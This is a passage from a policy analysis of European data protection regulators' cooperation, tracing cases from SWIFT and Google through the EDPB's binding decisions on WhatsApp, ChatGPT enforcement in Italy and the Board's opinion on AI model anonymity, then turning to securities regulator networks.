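The next case was an emergency that began in June 2006, when American newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been obtaining records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carried messages between almost 8,000 financial institutions. SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a centre in the United States, where the Treasury could demand them to trace terrorist funding.

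The Working Party announced in July that its members would work together, and adopted an opinion on 22 November. SWIFT had described itself as a mere carrier acting for the banks. Under the Directive, that would have made it a "processor", with fewer duties than a controller. The Working Party concluded that SWIFT made too many decisions of its own to be a processor. It found that SWIFT was a controller, that the banks shared responsibility with it, and that both had broken the law.

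SWIFT joined Safe Harbour in 2007, which gave its American centre a legal basis for holding European data. It then reorganised its network and opened a centre in Switzerland, so that messages between European banks no longer had to be copied to the United States. An agreement between the EU and the United States on the Treasury's access to the records took effect in August 2010.

The common opinion deserves only part of the credit. Belgium's authority, which was responsible for SWIFT, had found in September that the company was a controller and had broken Belgian law. It would have put pressure on SWIFT without the opinion, as would the scandal and the transatlantic negotiations. But the Belgian authority had no power over banks in Frankfurt or Madrid, and those banks learned from the opinion that their own regulators held them responsible too. This probably mattered, because SWIFT belongs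 to its member banks.

### How long search engines keep records

The search engine case is a better test because the Working Party asked for a specific time limit. A search engine typically records each query with the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and a cookie, a small file that lets the site recognise the same browser on later visits. In an opinion adopted on 4 April 2008, the Working Party asked companies to delete or anonymise these records within six months. Google and Microsoft were keeping them for 18 months.

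Later that year, Google cut its retention period to nine months. The Article 29 Working Party (2009) welcomed this in a letter to the company but was "not convinced" by its reasons for exceeding the six-month guideline. Microsoft said in December 2008 that it was prepared to meet the guideline but wanted its competitors to do the same. Yahoo went further than the Working Party had asked and announced that it would anonymise most of its records after 90 days, down from 13 months.

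The Working Party invited the three companies and Ixquick, a smaller search engine, to its February 2009 plenary and questioned them on retention, anonymisation and whether European law applied to them. In January 2010 Microsoft dropped its condition. It announced on the blog of its search engine, Bing, that it would delete IP addresses after six months, and said it had written to the Working Party that day to tell it so (Bing, 2010).

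Microsoft gave several reasons for shortening the period, including its business needs, the state of competition and its discussions with regulators. It was then far behind Google in search, and a stricter privacy policy was one way to stand out. Those commercial reasons could explain why Microsoft shortened the period but don't explain why it chose six months, which was exactly the Working Party's figure. Microsoft probably took that figure from the common text, even if competition was part of its motive for the change.

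The Working Party's opinion was not enough to hold the companies to the retention period it recommended. Google stayed at nine months, and in 2011 Yahoo announced that it would keep search records for 18 months, longer than it had before the opinion. No authority had ordered Yahoo to keep them for less time.

The companies also had their own definitions of anonymisation. A typical IP address at the time consisted of four numbers, and Google removed the last one, which left 254 connections from which the search could have come. The Working Party pointed out that this might not be enough, particularly if the searches remained linked to one another. Someone who looks up their own name, their street and a rare illness may be easy to identify without an IP address.

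In May 2010 the Working Party wrote to all three companies again, asking them to let outside auditors check their claims. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, it also wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. Turning to a foreign ally was sensible, but it also showed how little the Working Party could do alone.

### Google's 2012 privacy policy

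In their next dispute with Google, the members used their national powers together. On 24 January 2012 the company announced that it would replace some 70 privacy policies with one. The new policy let it combine what it knew about a person from different services, such as their searches, location, the videos they watched on YouTube and the emails they sent. Nine days later the Working Party asked Google to delay the change until it had analysed the policy. Google went ahead on 1 March.

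The Working Party had asked the French authority to lead the analysis. The authority sent Google two long questionnaires, in March and May, and studied the replies for the group. The Article 29 Working Party (2012) set out the results on 16 October in a letter to Larry Page, Google's chief executive. The chairman's signature would normally have been enough, but this time the heads of the national authorities, who could investigate Google in their own countries, signed it as well.

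The regulators found that Google told its users too little. Users could not work out which data a particular service processed or for what purpose. Google usually told nothing to "passive" users, people who only visited another company's website that carried Google's advertisements or tracking tools. Google also failed to give a maximum or typical period for keeping personal data, despite repeated questions.

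The findings on combining data were the most precise. Under the Directive, a company needed a legal ground for using personal data, and three might have applied here: the person's consent, a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest of the company that the person's rights did not outweigh. In an appendix to the letter, the Article 29 Working Party's *Google Privacy Policy* (2012) identified eight purposes for which Google combined data and checked each against these grounds.

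Four of Google's purposes for combining user data had a legal ground. These were providing services for which the user had asked for the combination, such as seeing contacts in Gmail, as well as security, the Google Account itself and academic research. There was no legal ground for the other four, which were personalising services without the user's direct knowledge, developing and marketing products, advertising, and analysing how people used websites. Users had not validly consented to these because they did not know how much data Google was combining, and Google had not shown that any contract required the combination. The Working Party judged that the users' rights outweighed Google's interest in combining data so extensively.

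A person using Google's social network on a phone had to opt out in six places to avoid personalised advertisements, so the Working Party recommended a single place. It also asked Google to extend to the rest of Europe a concession that German regulators had won for websites using Google Analytics, a tool for measuring their traffic. In Germany, these websites signed a special contract, could shorten their visitors' IP addresses, and had a guarantee that Google would not combine the data with data from its other services.

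Google had until 15 February 2013 to comply. It made no significant changes, according to the French authority, and on 26 February the Working Party set up a taskforce of the French, Spanish, Italian, German, Dutch and British authorities. The German member was the authority for Hamburg, where Google has its German office. The taskforce met Google in March. On 2 April all six authorities opened formal proceedings because, the French authority said, it was "now up to each national data protection authority" to investigate under its own law (quoted in Out-Law, 2013). European Sources Online's *European data watchdogs target Google over privacy* calls this the first coordinated formal procedure by EU states against a single company on privacy.

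### Six outcomes from one set of findings

The six authorities had the same evidence about the same policy, and they had agreed on what was wrong with it. They ended the cases as follows:

| Authority | Date | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 18 December 2013 | three fines and an order to comply | €900,000 |
| France | 3 January 2014 | fine and a public notice on Google's French site | €150,000 |
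| Italy | July 2014 | order to comply within 18 months | none |
| Hamburg | September 2014 | order to change how Google combined data | none |
| Netherlands | 15 December 2014 | order backed by a daily penalty | up to €15 million |
| United Kingdom | January 2015 | signed undertaking to make changes | none |

Most of the difference came from national law. The Directive required each country to provide for sanctions but did not say how large they should be. According to the news report *Google appeals French fine as data privacy row continues* (2014), the French fine was the legal maximum and the largest the authority had ever imposed, but Google had made $15 billion in one quarter of the previous year, or the amount of the fine about every two minutes.

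The French authority had ordered Google to announce the decision on its French home page. Google fought this order harder, asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend it. The court refused on 7 February 2014, and Google posted the notice.

Spain's total was six times as high because Spanish law allowed up to €300,000 for a serious infringement and the authority found three. Google had combined data without valid consent, kept it indefinitely and made it hard for people to exercise their rights. The authority found breaches of seven articles of Spanish law, but it treated four of them as a single offence because each followed from the same poor information. It also counted 24 uses of verbs such as "may" and "can" in eight pages of Google's text, which left readers unsure what Google did with their data.

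Unlike a fine, the Dutch order penalized Google only if it failed to change its practices by the end of February 2015. The company would then owe €60,000 a day, up to €15 million. Google rewrote parts of its policy and began asking people who opened new accounts for permission to combine their data. The Dutch authority then gave Google until the end of December to get consent from existing users. The authority did not collect the penalty at that point, but Google could still have faced one of up to €5 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

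In Britain, the ICO could impose a fine only for a serious breach that was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and it concluded that Google's new privacy policy had not caused any. WiredGov's *Google to change privacy policy after ICO investigation* (2015) reproduces the ICO's account of the case. Google made two rounds of changes in 2014 while talking to the ICO. It promised to make the remaining changes by 30 June 2015 and to take further steps over two years, including testing future changes on users. In return, the ICO agreed not to issue an enforcement notice.

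The differences created a problem for Google as well as for the regulators, because it now had both a common list of European recommendations and a separate set of demands from each authority. In September 2014, after the first fines, the Working Party sent Google another common list, this time of measures it could take to comply. The regulators had shown Google a draft at a meeting in Paris in July, according to MarTech's *EU Seeking Numerous Google Privacy Disclosures, Policy Changes* (2014). They had failed to agree on punishments, and no common text could have resolved that, but they could still agree on what Google should change.

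The remedies converged to some extent. When the Spanish authority (AEPD) checked on Google in 2015, it found a single page where people, with or without an account, could see and control much of what the company had recorded. Google had set limits of 63 days for deleting data from its active systems and 180 days for backups, counted from the event that triggered deletion. It had also promised to tell Spanish users that YouTube belonged to Google, as it had already done in the Netherlands. The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, the decision that closed the file, records that Google's policy on anonymising data was consistent with the Working Party's opinion.

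The common findings affected what the authorities did. According to a summary of the Dutch case published by Mondaq, the joint inquiry triggered the six national ones. Some of those authorities would probably have investigated Google anyway. The French authority had already fined it €100,000 in 2011 for collecting data from private wireless networks with its Street View cars. But working separately, the authorities would have started at different times and asked different questions, and a smaller one might not have taken on the company at all. Because one authority did the first analysis, the others could start from its results.

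Google refused the request for a delay in February 2012 and let the deadline of February 2013 pass without significant changes. It made them only after six authorities had opened cases under national law. In Google's case, the sequence supports Newman's view. Google ignored the common text while it was only advice, even though the heads of the authorities had signed it, but took it seriously once the same people started to use their powers. This doesn't show that a large fine was necessary, since Google also made commitments to Britain and Italy, which imposed none.

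### Removing search results about people

Mario Costeja González found that a Google search for his name led to a newspaper's notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay his debts. Spain's authority ordered Google to remove the links, and Google appealed. In *Google Spain*, on 13 May 2014, the EU Court held that a search engine is the controller of the personal data in its results. People can ask it to remove links from the results for their name if the information is, for example, inadequate or no longer relevant, though the page itself can stay online. The Working Party then had to keep the national authorities from applying this new right in different ways.

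The Court sided with the Spanish authority, which had gone further than the Working Party's common position. In its 2009 letter to Google, the Working Party had agreed that the company was a mere conduit for information that a website's owner controlled. Google became responsible only when it continued to show data that the owner had removed or changed. The Spanish newspaper had not removed the notices, so on that reasoning Google would not have been the controller.

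Within weeks, Google began to accept requests to remove such links, known as delisting. It turned many of them down, and disappointed people complained to their national authorities, which had to answer them under a judgment that gave little detail. SCL's *Article 29 Working Party on Google Spain* (2014) reports that the members agreed in September on a common "tool-box" for handling the complaints. On 26 November they adopted guidelines with 13 criteria.

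The criteria are questions, including whether the person plays a role in public life, whether they are a child, whether the information is accurate and up to date, and whether it concerns their work or their private life. Others deal with journalism, criminal offences and sensitive subjects such as health. No single answer settles a case. A link to a report of a minor theft 20 years ago is a good candidate for removal if the person has no public role, but probably not if they are now running for office, because voters have an interest in finding it.

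The French and British authorities published the criteria in the guidelines and used them to decide the complaints they received. They would have had to decide these complaints even without the guidelines, because the Directive required them to hear anyone who complained and the Court had told them what right to protect. The guidelines gave officials in different countries the same questions to ask, but the 13 criteria had no fixed weights, so officials could still reach different answers.

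The guidelines also covered which domains delisting should apply to, a question the Court had not addressed. Google removed links only from the European versions of its search engine, such as google.fr, so anyone in Paris could still find them on google.com. The Working Party considered this limit too easy to get around and wrote that delisting should be effective on all relevant domains, including .com.

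In May 2015 the French authority turned this advice into an order, telling Google to remove links from every version of its search engine whenever Google granted a removal request. Google refused, but in early 2016 it offered instead to hide the links on all versions, including google.com, from anyone searching from the country of the person concerned. Searchers elsewhere would still see them on non-European versions. The authority rejected the offer and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

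The common text probably did not require the French authority to go this far. Google's compromise covered the .com domain for people searching from the same country. The authority argued that a person's right cannot depend on where someone else is. Google and several press freedom groups replied that if France could remove results worldwide, less democratic governments would claim the same power.

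Google appealed to the Conseil d'État, which asked the EU Court for a ruling. On 24 September 2019 the Court decided that EU law required a search engine to remove links from its versions for all the member states, but not from every version worldwide. The search engine also had to take measures that prevented people in the EU from finding the links through its other versions, or at least seriously discouraged them. The Court added that EU law did not forbid global delisting, so a national authority or court could order it after weighing the person's rights against freedom of information under national standards.

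Pressure from the French authority probably led Google to comply in part. The company first changed only its European sites. It conceded the point about google.com more than a year after the guidelines came out, once the authority had issued a formal order. The authority lost on its larger claim when the Conseil d'État annulled the fine in March 2020.

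## Where the Working Party's approach failed and what replaced it

The Board replaced the Working Party almost two years before France's highest administrative court annulled that fine. It brings together the same authorities but can overrule them in some disputes. The Working Party's weaknesses were visible long before 2018, although critics disagreed about whether it had too little power or too much.

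### The complaints against the Working Party

The Working Party's members had very unequal powers and resources, because the Directive let each country decide its regulator's fines, budget and staffing. Britain's ICO could not fine companies for breaking data protection law until 2010. Belgium's authority, which had found SWIFT in breach, never gained that power under the Directive, and in 2015 it had to sue Facebook in a Belgian court over the tracking of internet users. The Working Party's opinions were therefore harder to enforce in Belgium than in Spain, where the regulator could impose fines.

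This was hardly the Working Party's fault, since its members could not set their own budgets or powers. Working together reduced the problem a little, as it had when they shared the French analysis of Google's policy.

The Working Party also could not settle disagreements among its members. Authorities were free to ignore the result of a vote, even if they had voted in favour. Only the EU Court could settle a dispute, and it had to wait for a national court to refer a suitable case, so the disagreement over exam scripts lasted until 2017.

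The lack of a binding vote protected the national authorities' independence. The Directive required them to act "with complete independence", and a European body that could overrule them would have limited this, particularly while the Commission supplied the Working Party's secretariat. The lack of a binding vote probably also made agreement easier, since the authorities were not committed to following the texts they adopted.

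Critics also worried that companies could choose a lenient home authority. Facebook ran its European business from Dublin and argued that only Irish law applied to it. In 2013 a court in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein agreed and suspended the state authority's order that Facebook let people use pseudonyms. A year later, the EU Court made this defence harder by ruling in *Google Spain* that a local subsidiary selling advertisements was enough to bring Google under Spanish law. Privacy regulation may not have been Dublin's main attraction, though. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), Ireland's corporate tax regime drew Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and dozens of other technology companies there.

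Other critics thought the Working Party had too much influence. In January 2018, in SCL's *Is the Article 29 Working Party Undermining Itself?* (2018), the Dublin lawyers Adam Finlay and Katie O'Leary argued that its members were making law while claiming to interpret it. They gave three examples from the guidelines on the GDPR:

- The GDPR lets people take away a copy of the data they have "provided" to a company. The Working Party included data that the company had merely observed, such as the heart rate that a fitness tracker records.
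- Some organisations have to appoint a data protection officer, whose position the GDPR protects. The Working Party extended the same rules to organisations that appoint one voluntarily.
- The draft guidelines on transparency called for far more detail in privacy notices than the GDPR explicitly requires.

No parliament had voted on the guidelines, and a company could in principle ignore them, but the officials who would judge its conduct had helped to write them. Finlay and O'Leary also warned that overreach would backfire by giving organisations an excuse to dismiss the guidelines as activism.

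The complaint about data protection officers is the weakest of the three, since an organisation could avoid the extra duties by giving the employee a different title. The complaint about "provided" is harder to answer, but somebody has to decide what such a word covers before a case reaches court, and EU lawmakers had deliberately given that work to officials whom ministers could not instruct. The courts could still disagree. Finlay and O'Leary themselves noted that the EU Court had recently cited Working Party opinions as persuasive.

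Critics also had more opportunity to object than in the 2000s. In its last two years the Working Party published its main guidelines on the GDPR in draft and invited comments. Finlay and O'Leary criticized the transparency guidelines while they were still a draft, and the members revised them before adopting a final version in April 2018. But the members decided which comments to accept, so consultation only partly answered the complaint that nobody had elected them.

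### How the Board can overrule an authority

The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so the authorities no longer work with different national versions of one law. It also evened out their legal powers. For the most serious breaches, nearly every authority can now fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that operates in several member states normally answers to a single *lead authority*, the one in the country of its main establishment, which is usually its European headquarters. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop. The other authorities concerned can influence the result through a fixed procedure:

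1. The lead authority investigates and sends them a draft decision.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, it refers the dispute to the Board.
4. The Board settles the dispute under Article 65 of the GDPR, normally within one or two months and by a two-thirds majority. If it cannot reach that majority, a simple majority is enough in the two weeks that follow.
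5. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

Under Article 64 of the GDPR, any authority, the Board's chair or the Commission can also ask the Board for an opinion on a general question that affects more than one country. The Board has eight weeks to answer, or 14 if the subject is complex. If an authority does not intend to follow the opinion, the Board can issue a binding decision under Article 65. This power backed the Board's corrections to the national lists of high-risk processing in 2018.

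The Commission still has no vote, and it no longer supplies the secretariat, which comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The one-stop shop made a company's choice of home country more important, because national authorities could no longer open parallel cases, as six had against Google. If the lead authority was slow or lenient, the other authorities had to rely on Article 65.

### How WhatsApp's fine grew to €225 million

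Most of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became their lead authority. Other European regulators had criticised it for dealing with such companies too slowly and fining them too little, according to Euronews' *Ireland fines WhatsApp €225m for breaking EU data protection rules* (2021).

In December 2018, the Irish authority opened an investigation into what WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), told users and non-users about its use of their data. Both groups had complained. Users could let WhatsApp see the phone numbers in their address books, so it held some data about people who had never signed up.

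Two years later the Irish authority sent its draft decision to its counterparts in other countries. The draft proposed a fine of €30–50 million, according to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*. Eight authorities objected. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the Irish authority could not reach agreement with them and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021. The Board adopted its binding decision on 28 July.

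Part of the dispute was about what counts as personal data. WhatsApp turned the phone numbers of non-users into shortened codes, and several numbers could share the same code. The Irish draft treated the codes as no longer personal data. The Board disagreed, because WhatsApp had other information that could help identify the people behind them. It also found that WhatsApp had not properly explained which "legitimate interests" it was relying on to use people's data.

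The rest of the dispute was about how to calculate a fine. According to the Board's announcement, reproduced in EFDPO's *EDPB requests that Irish SA amends WhatsApp decision with clarifications on transparency* (2021), an authority should take every infringement into account, even when several arise from the same processing. It may also consider the whole corporate group's turnover when deciding how large a fine must be to deter the company, not only when checking the legal maximum. Including group turnover made a large difference for WhatsApp, a subsidiary of Facebook.

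The Board told the Irish authority to reassess the fine and increase it, but did not name a figure. On 2 September the authority announced four fines totalling €225 million, four and a half times the top of the range in the draft. Under the Working Party, a member that found another member's penalty too low could only have opened its own case under its own law.

### The litigation and the new deadlines

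WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It reasoned that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step, so WhatsApp should challenge the Irish authority's final decision in a national court.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned this on 10 February 2026. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision set out the Board's final position and left the Irish authority no discretion over the infringements, so it directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The Court therefore held that WhatsApp could sue and sent the case back to the General Court to rule on the merits, almost four and a half years after the fine.

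WhatsApp welcomed the judgment and called the Board an "unelected authority" whose decisions affect businesses and people across the EU, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The complaint resembles the one about the Working Party's guidelines, but it now has a better answer, because a company that loses under a binding decision can take the Board to court. But a well-funded company can also keep a case open for years.

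EU lawmakers have tried to shorten the earlier stages. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* describes a law they adopted in late 2025, which will apply to cross-border cases opened after 2 April 2027. A lead authority will have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 in exceptionally complex cases. Simpler cases will have a 12-month limit. In complex cases, the lead authority will also have to let the other authorities comment on a summary of the key issues, which should reveal disagreements before it settles on a draft.

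The deadlines are less strict than they look, since a decision remains valid even if the authority adopts it late. They are also not especially short. The Irish authority took about 24 months to produce its draft on WhatsApp, which would have exceeded the ordinary limit but met the extended one.

### ChatGPT and the return of the taskforce

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU. It therefore had no lead authority, and the one-stop shop did not apply. Each national authority could act against OpenAI on behalf of people in its own country, much as under the Directive.

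Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On 11 April the Garante lifted the ban on condition that OpenAI made several changes, including a publicity campaign to tell Italians how ChatGPT used their data.

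Within weeks, the ban led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, offer people a way to keep their data out of training and introduce an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante had not needed any other authority's agreement to impose the ban, and it had not yet fined OpenAI.

Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations of OpenAI in spring 2023. The Board set up a taskforce that April to coordinate them, as the Working Party had done for Google ten years earlier. The taskforce could share information and agree on questions for OpenAI, but it could not decide the cases.

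The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce published its report in May 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch. The members offered only "preliminary views" because their investigations were still under way, but they agreed on some useful points. An authority should examine each stage separately, since collecting texts from the web raises different questions from answering a user's prompt. A company cannot assume that it may train on information about someone's health, for example, just because it is on a public website, since the person may not have deliberately made it public. A company that collects data from the web is exempt from informing people individually only if it fully meets the legal conditions.

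These views left the investigations open. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, only the Garante had adopted a final decision about ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

### Why a court annulled Italy's fine

The Garante adopted that decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it in December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports the Garante's finding that OpenAI used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the data breach and lacked age checks.

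On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether any of these findings were right. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority formally recognised as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks before that date but decided the case almost nine months after it. The judge held that the case should have moved to Ireland in the meantime.

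The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that acquires a European establishment during a case. The judge relied instead on a 2019 opinion that the Board had adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The Board had concluded that a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision.

The Garante read the opinion differently. It argued that the transfer covered only continuing breaches. It had sent that part of the file to Ireland and kept the breaches that had ended before the Irish authority took charge. In support, it cited the Board's statement that the question arises "mainly" for continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that a court should not have to examine the nature of each breach to determine which authority may investigate it.

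The Tribunale di Roma acknowledged that the Board's opinion was not a primary source of law, but called it an authoritative guide to interpretation and gave it decisive weight. Non-binding guidance thus led the court to overturn the only final decision about ChatGPT's launch. Other authorities had read the opinion the same way and passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, makes a strong case that the ruling may have left no authority in charge of the period when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A lead authority gets its powers from a company's establishment in its country. OpenAI had none in Ireland at the launch, so it is doubtful that the Irish authority can punish what the company did then.

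The critique applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If an EU establishment of DeepSeek were recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, all their cases would fail. The Rome judge had a reasonable argument for a clear cut-off date, but a company under investigation can anticipate that date and act before it. The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up its subsidiary when it did.

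The Garante still acts alone against companies with no base in the EU. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for failings including poor information for users and a late impact assessment, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The Irish authority had more success with companies it already supervised. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adults in Europe. In August it asked the Irish High Court to stop X, the social network, from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case produced a common rule, so on 4 September the Irish authority asked the Board for an opinion on AI models. It noted in its request that the national authorities had no harmonised position.

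National regulators disagreed about whether a language model's parameters count as personal data. The parameters are billions of numbers, adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. The model does not store its training texts as a list of records. If the parameters are personal data, anyone who holds a copy of the model has duties under the GDPR. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority had argued that language models store no personal data at all.

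The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) came out on 17 December, three days before the extended legal deadline. Citing research in which people had extracted personal data from models, the Board concluded that a model trained on such data is not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

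For other models, the Board set a test with two conditions. Using reasonable means, the likelihood of each of the following must be insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

- somebody extracts personal data about them directly from the model
- somebody obtains such data by putting queries to the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities should start from the Working Party's three 2014 criteria for anonymisation and then consider who might get access to the model, what else those people know, and how much time and money an attack would take. The Board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation.

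Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters about its patients so that the model can draft new ones. If only the hospital's staff can use the model, the authority may accept less testing because few people could attack it. If the hospital publishes the model for anyone to download, the authority has to consider unknown attackers with unknown methods. A filter that stops the model from printing patients' names helps keep personal data out of its output, but may do nothing to prevent someone with a copy of the model from extracting that data directly from the parameters.

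As evidence, the hospital could show that it removed unnecessary personal data before training or used differential privacy during training. It could also report the results of attacks it had tried on its own model, such as *membership inference*, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Here, a successful attack would reveal that the person had been a patient. The Board warned that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried.

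The company has to keep records of all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the records that the measures worked, it may conclude that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

### What the Board left to national authorities

The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and described its list of evidence as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Two authorities could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is anonymous. The Opinion resembles the Working Party's delisting guidelines, which list 13 unweighted criteria, more than it resembles a laboratory standard.

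National authorities also have to judge whether a company may train a model without asking people for consent. The Board listed factors for weighing the company's legitimate interest against people's rights, such as whether people could reasonably expect a company to use their posts for this, but left each authority to decide which side prevails. It did not analyse the rules on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, although a large collection of web pages is likely to contain plenty of both.

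The consequences of unlawful training also depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, each authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects the model's later use, and a second company that adopts the model should have made appropriate checks on how the first one trained it. If the model has become anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its operation. A company therefore has a lot to gain from showing that its model is anonymous, but the standard that authorities apply is unquantified.

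The authorities have shown little sign of converging since. PPC Land describes a March 2026 analysis of 19 guidelines and regulatory actions on AI training, which found deep disagreement despite an apparent consensus on the permissible legal grounds. The Cross-Border Data Forum points to a widening gap between the amount of guidance and the number of formal decisions. Without decisions, it is hard to tell whether two authorities that cite the same Opinion would reach the same result.

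Lawmakers may answer part of the question first. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would also clarify that AI training can be a legitimate interest.

When Meta resumed training in May 2025, after a pause of almost a year, it gave clearer notices, made it easier to object and used technical measures to remove identifying details. The Irish authority had obtained the pause before it asked for the Opinion, so these changes were due at least partly to its direct power over the company.

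### Disputes that never reach a vote

Binding decisions under Article 65 solved the problem they were designed for, which was disagreement between authorities over a draft decision. When eight authorities thought Ireland's treatment of WhatsApp was too mild, they could have it changed, and the company could then challenge the result in court. But the procedure starts with a draft from the lead authority, so the other authorities cannot use it until that draft exists.

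The Board has tried to correct investigations that are too narrow. On the day the GDPR took effect in 2018, a complaint was filed about Meta's handling of sensitive data. The Irish authority declined to investigate part of it, the Board told it to do so, and the authority challenged the instruction in court. It lost in January 2025, almost seven years after the complaint.

Heavy fines are also hard to defend and collect. The privacy group noyb said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, though many of those fines were under appeal. In March 2026, days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed the company's fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

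Only 1.3% of GDPR cases in Europe between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to the Board's figures as reported by PPC Land. Persuasion accounts for some of this, as it did in France in 2013, but so do staff shortages and cumbersome procedures. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. It has too few legal specialists, and companies must submit procedural documents on paper, which the authority then scans and returns. It has asked the Portuguese parliament to reform the procedure. The GDPR obliges every member state to give its authority enough money and staff, but the Board cannot set national budgets.

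## When members of other regulator networks adopt agreed standards

Regulators of stock markets, banks, medicines and medical devices have often had to agree on standards without a shared law like the one Europe's data protection authorities had. Some of those standards were adopted in nearly every member's country, and others in only a few.

### Three studies of securities regulators

Researchers have looked closely at securities regulators, the agencies that police stock markets. One test case is insider trading, or dealing in shares on the basis of confidential information, which was still legal in most countries in the 1980s. In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) used data on 116 countries between 1977 and 2006 to study which adopted rules against insider trading and which went on to enforce them.

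The study found that countries with direct ties to a powerful foreign regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, were more likely to adopt insider trading rules. Members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a network that aims to include every country's securities regulator, were more likely to enforce the rules once they had them. The distinction between adopting and enforcing rules matters because a country can ban insider trading to please a large foreign market and then never prosecute anyone.

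The main difficulty is that countries choose their connections. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) offers a rival explanation, in which governments adopt and enforce these laws when they compete for foreign investment and fear that voters will punish them for a weak economy. A government in that position might also want good relations with American regulators, so the ties could result from its plans rather than cause them. In a later article, *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* (2014), Bach and Newman examined why countries join networks.

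Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, studied one network, the Committee of European Securities Regulators. Its standards were voluntary, but a member that adopted one wrote it into compulsory national rules. A panel of members reviewed each country's implementation item by item. Maggetti and Gilardi scored each item 1 if the country had implemented it, 0.5 if it had done so partially and 0 if it had not. Their sample was 29 regulators, from the EU's 27 member states, Norway and Iceland.

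They first compared the countries' records on three standards and a set of guidelines. Some countries had adopted everything in full, while others had adopted only some of the texts, only parts of them, or both. Austria and Iceland had adopted none of the three standards. The usual explanations of why countries comply with EU law did not fit this pattern. For example, Britain and Ireland, which already had similar rules, adopted everything, but so did Greece and Cyprus, whose rules had been among the least compatible.

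They then studied one standard in detail, a 2003 text on how regulators should enforce accounting rules. For each pair of regulators, they added up the years in which both had sat on the same board, committee or working group. A regulator with a high total was "central" to the network. By 2006, central regulators had adopted more of the standard than others had. Centrality and the number of national bodies involved in enforcement together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in adoption. By 2010 most of the other countries had caught up, so centrality was linked more to how soon a country adopted the standard than to whether it did.

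Committee work may not have caused the earlier adoption. Among newer EU members, regulators of larger financial industries tended to be more central in the network. A regulator with more at stake has a reason both to join working groups and to adopt standards quickly. Maggetti and Gilardi also chose a favourable case. The network was unusually formal, and the accounting text was its most consistently adopted standard. They therefore regard their results as a likely upper limit for European networks.

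In 2002, IOSCO drew up an agreement in which regulators promise to give one another information for investigations. Some countries had to change their secrecy laws before their regulators could sign. A third study, *Network relationships and standard adoption* (Van der Heijden and Schalk, 2019), tracked 104 regulators until 2015 to find out whether they signed because their partners had or because the best-connected regulators pressed them to. It counted two regulators as partners if they had a separate cooperation agreement with each other.

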